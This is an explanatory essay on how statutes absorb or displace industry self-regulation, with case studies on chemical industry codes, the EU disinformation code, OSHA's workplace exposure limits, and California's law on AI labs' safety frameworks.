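# What happens to industry self-governance once legislators step in

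## Self-governance, and the ways a statute can take it over

Industry self-governance is the practice by which an industry or profession writes and enforces rules for its own members without a legal duty to do so. Accountants, hospitals, chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators have all governed themselves in part through voluntary codes, peer review and certificates. Such arrangements can last for decades before legislators step in, often after an accident or a scandal, and pass a statute that either overrides the private rules or gives them the force of law. Some standards have grown stronger as a result, some have stayed fixed while the science behind them moved on, and some have become little more than paperwork. Since 2025 legislators have begun to pass statutes that take over the safety policies of artificial intelligence (AI) companies in the same way.

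### What a self-governing body does

In *Non-Judicial Enforcement of Transnational Private Regulation*, the legal scholar Colin Scott divides any system of regulation, public or private, into three parts: rules or goals, a way to notice when someone departs from them, and a way to correct whoever does.

British landscape architects built their system of self-governance with almost no help from the state. Their association dates from 1929. Lester describes in *The Development of Self-Regulation in Four UK Professional Communities* how it set its own entry examinations, later accepted approved university degrees in place of most of them, and still decides who gains chartered status. No statute reserves the work for its members, so a non-member may still design a park for a paying client.

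The power of such a body therefore depends on what membership is worth. Penalties usually run from a warning through a fine to expulsion, and expulsion frightens only people who need to belong. Diamond traders do, and Scott reports that a trader who ignores an arbitration ruling may have it displayed, with a photograph, in every affiliated exchange in the world. Scott expects an association to enforce its rules with little rigour if it needs its members more than they need it.

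### The bargain behind professional self-regulation

Doctors and lawyers hold more power than landscape architects because legislators delegated it to them. Both arrangements are usually called self-regulation. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997) places them on a range from rules private to one group to rules that a government minister must approve.

Legislators delegated the power to regulate mainly because they lacked the knowledge to use it. In *Professional Self-Regulation and the Public Interest in Canada*, Adams quotes a member of British Columbia's legislature who argued in 1886 that the public could not always judge a physician's qualifications and tended to discover incompetence only after harm was done. Economists argue that a legislature that wants to regulate a technical trade must pay to learn about it, monitor it and pursue offenders. Ogus notes that practitioners already have most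 of the knowledge, can amend informal rules faster, and can charge the expense to their own trade instead of to taxpayers.

*The Medical Profession and Self-Regulation* (Cruess and Cruess, 2005) describes a social contract in which physicians promise competence, integrity and service to others, and in return society grants them autonomy, status, good incomes and the privilege of regulating themselves. Legislators granted that privilege by statute, so they can also withdraw it.

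Critics doubt that professions kept their side of the bargain. Adams writes that some sociologists regard the talk of public service as cover for a monopoly. Ogus's survey of the economic research gives them some support. After allowing for the cost of training, researchers found strong evidence that licensing let dentists, lawyers, eyeglass sellers and dry cleaners earn more than they would in a competitive market, though the results for architects and several medical professions were less clear. Cruess and Cruess, themselves physicians, concede that medicine's standards were often weak and that doctors shielded poorly performing colleagues, but they still judge self-regulation better than outside control.

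The argument from expertise explains why outsiders would write bad rules for surgeons, but it gives no reason to think that surgeons will punish each other. Most statutes that follow a breakdown of trust try to keep the industry's knowledge while changing who checks compliance and punishes violations.

### Five routes into law

A statute can take over an industry's self-governance by absorption or by displacement. In absorption, the statute keeps the industry's own rules, plans or certificates and gives them legal force. In displacement, it transfers a function (rule-writing, inspection or discipline) from the industry to a public body. In practice there are five main routes, and a single statute may combine several.

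The usual way to copy a private standard into law is incorporation by reference, in which a law makes the standard binding by citing it, generally in one dated edition. In 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration made binding the limits on workplace chemicals that a private association of hygienists had published in 1968. The danger is ossification, in which a rule stays fixed after the knowledge behind it has changed, because revising it has become too slow or costly. Private rule-writers can revise their rules much faster than legislatures can. *Published company policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions of the AI company Anthropic's safety policy issued between September 2023 and July 2026. A legislature that had copied the first version into a statute would have needed eight amendments to keep up.

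**Ordering firms to write their own plans.** Management-based regulation requires a firm to write and follow its own safety plan, without dictating the plan's content in detail. Scholars also call it meta-regulation (Coglianese 2020, *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*). In 1996, for example, the US Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards in their own production and follow a written plan for controlling them. In a related model, a public agency enforces rules tailored to each firm. Ogus sees clear advantages in this model because the rules fit the firm's circumstances and its managers are more likely to believe in them. However, administering separate rules for every firm is expensive, so the model suits large firms best. It also encourages paper compliance (also called symbolic compliance or compliance theater), meaning policies, officers and records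 that satisfy the law without changing conduct.

**Accepting the industry's certificate.** A statute can treat a private body's certificate as proof that a firm meets public requirements, an arrangement called deemed status. In 1965, when Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, it treated privately accredited hospitals as meeting most of the programme's conditions.

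Under supervised self-regulation, a professional or industry body keeps its regulatory role while a public regulator oversees it. The Legal Services Act 2007 put such a regulator, the Legal Services Board, above the solicitors' professional body in England and Wales. Ogus sees a weakness in such arrangements because the supervisor depends on the body it supervises for information, which that body can withhold.

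**Replacing the inspectors** is the plainest form of displacement. US accounting firms used to review one another's audits of public companies. In 2002, Congress gave that job to inspectors from a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

### What "stronger standards" can mean

A legislator who promises stronger standards may mean a stricter text, better conduct or better outcomes. A stricter text lowers a limit or adds duties. Better conduct means that firms do more of what the text requires. Better outcomes are the results the public wants, such as fewer sick workers or fewer companies that collapse after a clean audit.

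A rule can become stricter, and conduct can improve by its measure, while workers' health gets worse. Suppose that paint manufacturers have a voluntary limit of 100 units for a solvent in workshop air, and that their plants average 60. Legislators set a legal limit of 50, and the plants bring their average down to 45. But they do so by moving half their production to another solvent, which the law does not list and which does more damage to the liver. Illness among the workers rises from 10 cases per thousand a year to 14.

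In *Effects of Regulation on Service Quality*, a study for the European Commission, Koumenta, Pagliero and Rostam-Afschar (2018) examined what happened when Britain tightened the requirements for driving instructors. Partly qualified instructors left, the number of fully qualified ones did not grow, and lessons became more expensive. Learners' pass rates fell and serious road accidents rose. The study also reviews American research that found more accidental deaths by electrocution in places with fewer qualified electricians, perhaps because householders did the wiring themselves.

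Much of the evidence on self-governance covers only conduct. In auditing, the standard measure is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which inspectors find that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. A falling rate means that auditors are documenting and testing more, which is an improvement, but an audit with too little evidence may still have reached the right conclusion. Complaint counts are even weaker evidence. Koumenta and colleagues cite a study in which complaints rose after the regulator opened more local offices, probably because people found it easier to complain.

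### Why cause is hard to establish

A scandal usually prompts both legislation and private reform. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress required US plants to report their toxic emissions to the public, and the American chemical industry created Responsible Care, a code of safe practice that its trade association made a condition of membership. Anyone who credits the law with a later fall in emissions has to separate its effect from the effects of the code and of the public alarm that led to both. Scandals also tend to happen when an industry is doing unusually badly, so some recovery would probably follow even if nobody did anything.

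Comparing members of a scheme with outsiders has limited value, because firms choose whether to join. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King recounts a 1999 study of Responsible Care, which then had no effective outside inspection and no penalties. Participants had worse environmental records than non-participants and were cutting their toxic emissions more slowly. The worse records may show only that firms with bad reputations had the most to gain from joining. The slower progress is harder to explain that way, and the industry responded by adding outside verification and a procedure for disciplining members.

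Firms also enter and leave the regulated group. If 80 of 100 plants have 5 injuries a year each and the other 20 have 30 each, the average is 10. A new law that drives the 20 worst plants out of business lowers the average to 5, although no surviving plant has changed anything. Whether this counts as success depends on where the work went. If it went to unregulated workshops, the injuries may have continued there without being counted.

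Timing can also distort estimates of a law's effect. Firms sometimes withdraw or soften voluntary commitments when these become, or are about to become, enforceable. A researcher who uses the year before the law as the baseline will then measure from an artificially low point and overstate the law's benefits.

A good comparison measures the same outcome, before and after the law, in a group the law covered and a similar group it did not. If accidents fall from 10 to 7 in a state with the new law and from 10 to 8 in a neighbouring state without it, the best estimate of the law's effect is a reduction of 1, not 3. This assumes that accidents would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both states, which is doubtful when the scandal that prompted the law happened in only one of them. Koumenta and colleagues find the most credible results in studies of occupations that switched from one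 legal regime to another, and warn that effects can take years to appear. Researchers should also track firms that close or leave, and prefer counts that the regulated firms do not produce themselves. Few industries have data that meet all these conditions, and for rare disasters, such as reactor accidents, there may be no usable count.

### AI labs' safety frameworks

A safety framework is an AI lab's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply when it finds them. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, as a voluntary policy, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Typically a lab names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and promises to add security and restrict use if tests show that a model has it. The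 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these promises "if-then commitments". METR found that nine of the twelve policies set such thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development itself. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concluded that vague wording makes it hard to determine whether companies have kept their promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the law's reliance on the companies partly to their holding much of the relevant expertise, which was also why legislators trusted physicians in 1886.

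### The cases

In several of the older transitions the decisive act was an agency's rule under an existing statute, and the date is then the rule's.

| Industry | Date of statute or rule | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace chemical limits (US) | 1970 statute, 1971 rule | Copying the standard |
| Meat safety (US) | 1996 rule | Firms' own plans |
| Toxic-waste planning (US states) | From 1989 | Firms' own plans |
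| Equal employment (US) | 1964 | Firms' own policies, which courts came to treat as evidence of compliance |
| Privacy (EU) | 2016 | Firms' own policies and records |
| Hospital accreditation (US) | 1965 | Accepting the certificate |
| Credit ratings (US) | 1975 rule | Accepting the certificate |
| Nuclear power (US) | 1954; industry's own institute from 1979 | Industry body alongside an existing public regulator |
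| Solicitors (England and Wales) | 2007 | Supervising the professional body |
| Auditing (US) | 2002 | Replacing the inspectors |
| Online disinformation (EU) | 2022 | Copying the standard, as a benchmark that firms may decline to sign |
| AI labs (California) | 2025, in force 2026 | Firms' own plans |

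## What firms do while a law is coming

Legislators usually hold hearings and circulate drafts for years before passing a law, so it rarely surprises the industry it covers. In the meantime, firms can tighten their voluntary rules, leave them alone or drop them. Their choice depends largely on whether they expect the law to pass and how much their voluntary promises would disadvantage them if it did.

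### A code without penalties

Responsible Care, the code that the American chemical industry created after Bhopal, shows how a voluntary scheme works when nobody punishes the firms that ignore it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the code in October 1989, near the end of a decade in which the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Members had to accept ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The practices covered which procedures to set up and which specialists to employ, but each firm decided how much pollution to cut. A firm could meet the waste-reduction requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less office paper.

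Each firm graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, and one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules limit the penalties that competitors may impose on one another.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members nevertheless improved faster than other chemical firms. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of emissions that US factories have reported since 1987, and followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms until 1996. Only 130 of those firms took part in the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

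King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because the register covers both chlorine gas and food colouring and raw tonnage would have made a poor comparison. They based the weights on the quantity at which an accidental spill triggers emergency rules. That quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions differed from that estimate.

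Members did not improve faster than other firms, but they improved clearly more slowly only in the simpler of the two statistical models. The difference was not statistically significant in the stricter model, which in effect compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. Few firms joined or left in those years, so the stricter model had few changes to compare. The study is good evidence that the code brought members no extra improvement and weak evidence that it held them back.

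The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members made faster cuts after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it. They also allow that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Their main explanation is that all members carry the same badge, so outsiders cannot tell the careful companies from the careless ones, and a poor performer can join without improving.

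Later researchers tried to separate the effect of joining from the kind of firm that joins. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that members' plants polluted more than equivalent plants outside the programme. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, found that members had fewer accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. An explosion costs a company far more than a steady leak of solvent, which may have given firms a reason to follow the safety practices.

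From 2005 the association required every member to obtain a certificate from an outside auditor. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with other firms at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant average effect on accidents. King argues in a later essay for the Tuck School of Business that successful programmes combine impartial checks with coercion from outside the industry, either by campaigners or by a government that threatens to regulate. Certification supplies the checks but not the coercion, which may explain these results.

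### How the threat of law changes the calculation

Even an industry body that can punish its members has a reason to do so sparingly. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) mathematically models a body, such as a stock exchange, that polices its own members for fraud. In the model, a customer gives a broker money to invest but cannot see how the investment turned out, so the broker can understate the result and keep the difference.

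To protect themselves, customers can rely on the industry body to inspect brokers and fine those who cheat, or they can pay a broker a bonus for reporting a good result. Fines are cheaper for customers, but they deter cheating only if inspections are frequent enough. Because bonuses are income for brokers, a body that serves its members will inspect less often than customers would like, and customers will pay bonuses to keep brokers honest.

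Suppose, for illustration, that cheating gains a broker 10 and the fine is 100. If the chance of inspection is 10%, the expected fine is 10, which cancels the gain, so customers don't need to pay a bonus. If the chance is 4%, the expected fine is only 4, and customers must pay a bonus of 6 to make honesty worthwhile. Suppose the industry body prefers 4%, because fewer inspections would require a bonus so large that too many customers would stay away.

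Suppose a government can also inspect, but at greater cost because it knows less about the trade. It wants a 7% chance of inspection and no more, because beyond that point its inspections would cost customers more than they saved in bonuses. If the body stays at 4%, the government adds the other three percentage points at its higher cost. Customers bear that cost, some leave, and the brokers lose business. The body therefore does better to inspect at 7% itself. The bonus then falls from 6 to 3, and the government does not inspect anyone.

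The industry body enforces just enough to keep the government out, so its enforcement rate depends on the government's threshold for acting, not on the 10% that would make cheating pointless. If the government would act only below 5%, the body would settle at 5%. An observer would see a diligent industry body and an idle regulator, and might wrongly conclude that the regulator was unnecessary.

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) tested the prediction in a laboratory in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*. They recruited 168 participants in Prague and paired them over ten rounds, with one playing the industry body and the other the government. Each chose no inspection, a low inspection rate or a high one, and the industry body chose first. In the main version, the industry body earned 17 points from a low rate if the government did not inspect. But the government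 then did better by inspecting, which cut the industry body's earnings to 10. A high rate from the start earned the industry body 11 and gave the government no reason to inspect.

In the last few rounds, 50% to 60% of pairs reached the predicted outcome, compared with 11% expected from random choices. Players in the government's role almost always chose well. Those in the body's role learned more slowly because they had to anticipate the government's reply. They could also see the payoffs, whereas a real trade association has to guess how far it can go before legislators lose patience.

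The prediction depends on who moves first. Van Koten (2015), in a follow-up paper subtitled *Blossom Or Perish?*, found that when the self-regulatory body and the government choose at the same time, the government does all the inspecting and the body does none. While a bill is pending, the industry can act and legislators can watch what it does. Once a regulator has its own inspectors and budget, the industry has much less to gain by acting early.

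The best-known test of the threat effect outside the laboratory uses the same register of toxic releases. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) start from the fact that people must spend time and money to get a law passed. If a law would be worth 12 to residents and the campaign would cost them 5, firms can head it off with voluntary cuts worth slightly more than 7, because the law would then add less than the 5 needed to win it. Maxwell and colleagues measured the threat by membership of conservation groups across US states, and found that growing membership led firms to reduce their toxic releases. Conservationists can also protest at factories or press officials to enforce existing rules, so the result shows that firms respond to organised pressure, which includes more than the threat of a new law.

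Voluntary measures also weaken the demand for a law. In survey experiments for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. An industry therefore has a strong reason to sign up every company, and any large firm can spoil the effect by leaving. The experiments probably overstate how much a voluntary programme can achieve once a legislature is at work, because opinions in a survey are easier to shift than a bill in committee.

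It is less clear whether the public gains from this bargain. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a theoretical model of how regulators, firms and activists respond to one another, which implies that self-regulation saves the state administrative expense but also leads to delays.

### Retreat: the EU's disinformation code

A promise a firm makes to hold off a law loses much of its value when the law arrives anyway. If the law will also make the promise enforceable, keeping it becomes more burdensome. Both changes encourage firms to retreat from their promises. The same incentives are at issue in Anthropic's 2026 change to its commitment to pause AI development. The clearest record of retreat comes from the European Union's code on disinformation.

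The EU launched its Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018 as a voluntary scheme and strengthened it in 2022. The new version contained 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures. Among other things, signatories agreed to cut off advertising money from sites that spread falsehoods, make political advertising transparent, give researchers access to data and work with independent fact-checkers. Each company chose which measures to accept. According to its preamble, the code was meant to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The platforms that signed in 2022 therefore knew that a legal version might follow.

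In 2024 the European Commission began converting the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation into a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. It finished in February 2025, and the change took effect on 1 July. Platforms may still decline to sign. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* (2025), independent auditors now check signatories' commitments every year, and a platform has one month to act on a negative finding. A platform that declines a measure has to show that its own alternative works at least as well, and the Commission may treat an unexplained refusal as a possible breach of the Act.

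In January 2025, before any of this took effect, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok filed new lists of the measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit that has itself signed the code, counted one subscription for each measure that each service accepted. Its *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) reports that the total fell 31%, from 855 in 2022 to 586 in 2025. Subscriptions to measures on fact-checking fell from 73 to 26, on political advertising from 105 to 47, and on support for researchers from 82 to 39.

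The headline figure understates how far firms withdrew, because many of the surviving subscriptions concern the running of the code itself, including its public website, reporting and task force. Without those three categories, subscriptions fell 44%, from 490 to 273. X, formerly Twitter, is not in the count because it had already left the code after Elon Musk bought it.

The nonprofit's fuller brief gives slightly different counts for a few services. With those counts, the totals are 845 and 581, which is also a fall of 31%.

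| Service | Owner | Measures accepted, 2022 | Measures accepted, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | Microsoft | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing Search | Microsoft | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | Microsoft | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| Google Advertising | Google | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | Google | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | Google | 70 | 55 | −21% |
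| Instagram | Meta | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | Meta | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp | Meta | 33 | 30 | −9% |
| Messenger | Meta | 34 | 31 | −9% |

The companies gave short reasons. Microsoft argued that the fact-checking measures were out of proportion to the risks on LinkedIn and Bing. Yet in its own 2024 risk assessment for the same Act, LinkedIn rated the risk of election misinformation as high and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its safeguards. Google called fact-checking measures neither relevant nor practicable for Search and YouTube, and referred to other tools without naming them. LinkedIn also dropped measures on media literacy and safe design, citing "auditing challenges" and terms too vague to audit. Of the reasons given, this one most directly links a withdrawal to the coming enforcement.

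All 26 surviving fact-checking subscriptions belonged to Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Meta wrote that it would keep the whole chapter under review, and TikTok made its commitments conditional on other signatories with similar services doing the same. YouTube, the most obvious similar service, had just dropped every fact-checking measure, so TikTok could have argued from the first day that its condition had failed. Democracy Reporting International expected TikTok to follow if Meta withdrew. Such a condition makes sense for a firm that fears being the only one bound, but it also means one company's exit can release the others.

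American politics may have contributed to the cuts but was probably not the main cause. On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the company's fact-checking programme in the United States. The Commission published the new lists two weeks later, as an administration hostile to European platform rules took office. If politics had been the main cause, Meta should have cut the most, but it cut less than any other firm, while Microsoft, which had made no comparable announcement, cut the most. Meta's behaviour suggests that the law also held some commitments in place. It abandoned fact-checkers in the United States, where no such statute applied, but kept nine of its eleven fact-checking measures for Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Stephan Mündges of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network told Jahangir (2025), in *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation*,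 that if Meta replaced fact-checkers there with Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections, it would have to demonstrate that the system was effective.

Bans on political advertising explain part of the fall in subscriptions. Google Advertising and TikTok each dropped all 24 of their measures on the subject because they do not accept such advertisements. Political advertising as a whole accounts for 58 of the 269 lost subscriptions, and without it the total still fell by 28%. The bans are a weak reason to withdraw. TikTok had barred paid political advertisements since 2019 and still signed up to the measures in 2022. Political actors got around its rules during the Romanian elections, so reports on enforcement would have been useful. Google announced its ban in November 2024 because a separate EU regulation on political advertising was due in October 2025, and it considered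 the regulation's definitions too broad to apply reliably.

A platform could also reasonably drop a voluntary measure that duplicates a legal duty. The Digital Services Act already gives researchers a route to platform data, which may be one reason every platform abandoned the commitment to fund an independent body to vet researchers. But the code was often more specific than the Act. Only reports under the code gave figures on how many researchers had applied for data under the Act and how many applications the platforms had approved. A firm can also keep a duplicate promise with little extra work, so duplication is a reason to withdraw mainly when each extra promise brings another audit.

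The most serious objection is that many of the 855 subscriptions had meant little in practice. A 2024 study of the platforms' own reports, by Mündges and Kirsty Park, found only partial compliance and large gaps in the data. In December 2024 the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, whose members depend partly on platform money, concluded that most platforms had failed to show that they were carrying out the fact-checking chapter. If so, conduct changed less than the count suggests, and the withdrawals exposed a failure that already existed. This fits the legal explanation well, because a platform risked little by breaking a promise until auditors were due to check it, and the prospect of an audit forced each company to keep the promise or withdraw it. The remaining subscriptions may therefore reflect more accurately what platforms do.

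Enforceability is the best single explanation for the pattern because it accounts for both the timing and LinkedIn's stated reason, though there is no comparable code that stayed voluntary to confirm it. The 2025 count is therefore a poor baseline for judging the Act.

The value of the remaining commitments depends on the audits. Mündges told Jahangir that platforms had considerable room to set the benchmarks auditors apply, and that nobody could measure the quality of the audits without guidance from the Commission. A platform that dropped a measure in January 2025 replaced a specific promise, often with a number attached, with a general duty to reduce risk that it could partly define for itself.

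## When a voluntary standard is copied into law

Platforms could escape the EU's disinformation code by withdrawing from it. American employers had no such option in 1971, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) turned a private list of limits on workplace chemicals into federal law. Most of the limits OSHA adopted are still in force, although the group that wrote the list has since tightened more than 200 of its own.

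### How the limits became law

The list came from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private association whose members work for government agencies and universities. Each figure on it, called a threshold limit value (TLV), is a concentration in workplace air that the association believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. The association updates the list every year, and employers are free to ignore it.

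The 1968 edition entered federal law in two steps. The Department of Labor first applied about 400 of its limits to companies with federal contracts. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 then gave OSHA two years to adopt existing federal standards and "national consensus" standards without hearings or public comment. As OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) recounts, the agency used this power in 1971 to extend the contractors' limits to employers generally and added about 25 more from a private standards body.

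The main argument for copying a voluntary standard into law is that it is fast. By copying existing standards, OSHA had about 425 enforceable limits almost as soon as it existed. Under its ordinary procedure, it completed only 24 standards for individual substances by 1988, and at that rate 425 would have taken about 300 years. In 2003, the new public regulator of auditors similarly adopted the profession's existing standards as a stopgap.

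A legal limit does not guarantee compliance. Howard's *Setting Occupational Exposure Limits* reports that 31% of the air samples inspectors took for quartz dust between 1993 and 1999 exceeded the legal limit. Inspectors often go where they expect problems, so the share across all workplaces was probably lower.

Many of the values on the list were already old when they were copied into law. Howard, then director of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research body that advises OSHA, wrote that nobody had rigorously reviewed many of the 1968 values since the late 1940s. Most of them protect against immediate effects such as irritation or poisoning and take little account of later research on illnesses that develop over years at lower concentrations.

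Congress expected OSHA to update the standards, and a Senate report called it "essential" to keep improving them as knowledge advanced. But OSHA's power to adopt existing standards without its full procedure expired after two years. From then on, changing even one number required that procedure and a great deal of proof, although OSHA had not had to prove anything about the limits when it adopted them.

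### What it takes to change a limit

The Supreme Court set the level of proof in 1980, when it rejected OSHA's attempt to cut the limit for benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA had reasoned that since nobody knew of a safe level, it should choose the lowest one that industry could achieve. The leading opinion held that OSHA must first show that workers face a "significant" risk at the existing limit. It gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of death as an example of such a risk, and OSHA has since treated one extra death per thousand workers over a 45-year career as clearly significant. OSHA did not issue a new benzene limit until 1987.

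OSHA must also show that employers have the technology to meet a new limit and that the cost will not threaten the industry's existence. If someone sues, the agency must support these findings with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than most federal agencies face.

Meanwhile the hygienists kept revising their limits. By 1987, the voluntary limit was stricter than the legal one for 234 substances, and another 168 had a voluntary limit but no legal one (Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport, 1991, *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard*). OSHA calculated that reviewing the chemicals in use one at a time would take decades, so it put 428 of them into a single rule, using the hygienists' latest list to decide which to include. The rule, issued in January 1989, lowered 212 limits and created 164 new ones. OSHA expected it to prevent 683 deaths a year.

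Trade associations and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, both sued. The trade associations argued that OSHA had grouped too many substances together to justify any of the limits properly, while the AFL-CIO argued that the limits were too weak. In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992), a federal appeals court agreed with both that OSHA had taken shortcuts, and it struck down the entire rule, although the parties had challenged only 23 of the limits.

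The judges accepted that one rule could cover hundreds of substances, but they required OSHA to prove its case for each one. For most of them, OSHA had summarised a few studies and set a limit without estimating how much harm the old limit caused or explaining why the evidence supported the new one. For vegetable oil mist it cited no studies at all. It had often set limits well below the level at which studies showed harm, to leave a margin of safety, without explaining how it chose the margin. Some limits were too lax by its own estimates. OSHA calculated that vinyl bromide, a carcinogen, would still kill 40 in every thousand workers at the new limit, and its only explanation for not going lower was a lack of time and staff.

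The court also wanted proof of feasibility for each industry. OSHA had set a limit for perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, and compared the cost to dry cleaners with the sales and profits of the whole "personal services" sector, which includes barbers, funeral homes and photography studios. If the sector made $100 million in profit, dry cleaners made $10 million of that, and compliance cost them $4 million, the cost would be 4% of the sector's profits but 40% of the dry cleaners'. OSHA had also not examined the factories that use the same solvent to degrease metal. By the court's reasoning, OSHA may need 15 separate analyses for a solvent used in 15 industries.

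About nine in ten of the new limits matched the hygienists' figures exactly. The court let OSHA rely on the hygienists' association as it would on any expert adviser, but held that the agency still had to make the findings the Act required. The hygienists do not make those findings, because they consider only health, whereas the Act also requires proof of feasibility. They also set some values merely to prevent irritation or nuisance. The association opposes turning its figures into legal standards without further analysis. The court accepted that OSHA's method might have been the only practical way to update the limits, but held that only Congress could authorise it.

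OSHA returned to enforcing the older limits on 22 March 1993, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*, a federal training guide. In 1995 it tried a smaller update. It narrowed a list of 60 substances to 20 and then to seven, studied those seven for several years and dropped the project without proposing a rule. One reason it gave was that employers had already voluntarily reduced exposure to some of the seven. Employers can reduce exposure even when the legal limits don't change, at least where they have other reasons to act.

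### How long a standard takes

OSHA's other standards are also slow to issue, not only its chemical limits. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 major standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months from the first public step to the final rule. That is more than twice as long as AI labs have had safety frameworks. Health standards averaged six years and four months. The slowest standard took 19 years, and the fastest, the 1989 update that the court struck down, took 15 months.

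These averages understate the problem because they include only standards that OSHA finished. In 2012 it still had not finished its silica standard, begun in 1997, or its beryllium standard, begun in 2000.

Officials and outside experts blamed procedure, shifting priorities and the courts for OSHA's slow rulemaking. OSHA staff need an employer's permission to visit a workplace and study feasibility. Consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months. The agency's head typically leaves after about three years, and the successor often has different priorities. In the late 1990s OSHA assigned nearly 50 people, instead of the usual five, to a rule on repetitive strain and similar injuries. Other projects stalled, and Congress then cancelled the rule.

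Deadlines seem to speed up OSHA's work. When Congress or a court had set a timetable, OSHA took four years and seven months on average to issue a standard, about half as long as it otherwise did. Part of the difference may be because Congress exempted at least three of the nine standards with timetables from some procedural steps. The Environmental Protection Agency must review certain air-pollution standards at least every eight years, but no law requires OSHA to review its own.

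OSHA has limits for about 470 substances, although American companies make or import more than 7,600 chemicals in large quantities. Nearly all the limits date from 1971. In June 2026 OSHA still acknowledged on its website that many of them are "outdated and inadequate". By its own count, it has set new limits under its full procedure for only 16 substances since 1970.

Since October 2013, OSHA has published stricter limits from other bodies beside its own, according to the trade magazine ISHN's *OSHA focuses on outdated permissible exposure limits*. It recommends that employers consider these limits but does not enforce them. Many large companies already set stricter limits internally, and Howard notes that specialists warn clients that meeting the 1971 limits may not protect them from lawsuits. The old limits therefore probably matter most in smaller firms, which seldom employ such specialists.

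### Beryllium, from 1949 to 2017

Beryllium is a light metal used in aircraft parts and nuclear weapons. Inhaling it can cause lung cancer and chronic beryllium disease, an incurable scarring of the lungs. *OSHA Issues New Beryllium Standards*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, traces the legal limit to 1949, when the Atomic Energy Commission set a maximum of 2 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over a working day. OSHA adopted the same figure in 1971. It proposed a lower limit in 1975 but never adopted that proposal.

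| Year | Legal limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | Hygienists' voluntary limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 2 | 2 |
| 1988 | 2 | 2 |
| 2009 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 2017 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The hygienists also left their own figure unchanged for decades, although NIOSH was recommending a better limit of 0.5 by 1988. The slowness of the law therefore explains only part of the delay. When the hygienists finally cut their figure in 2009, they needed only a decision by their own association. OSHA had started work nine years earlier and needed another eight.

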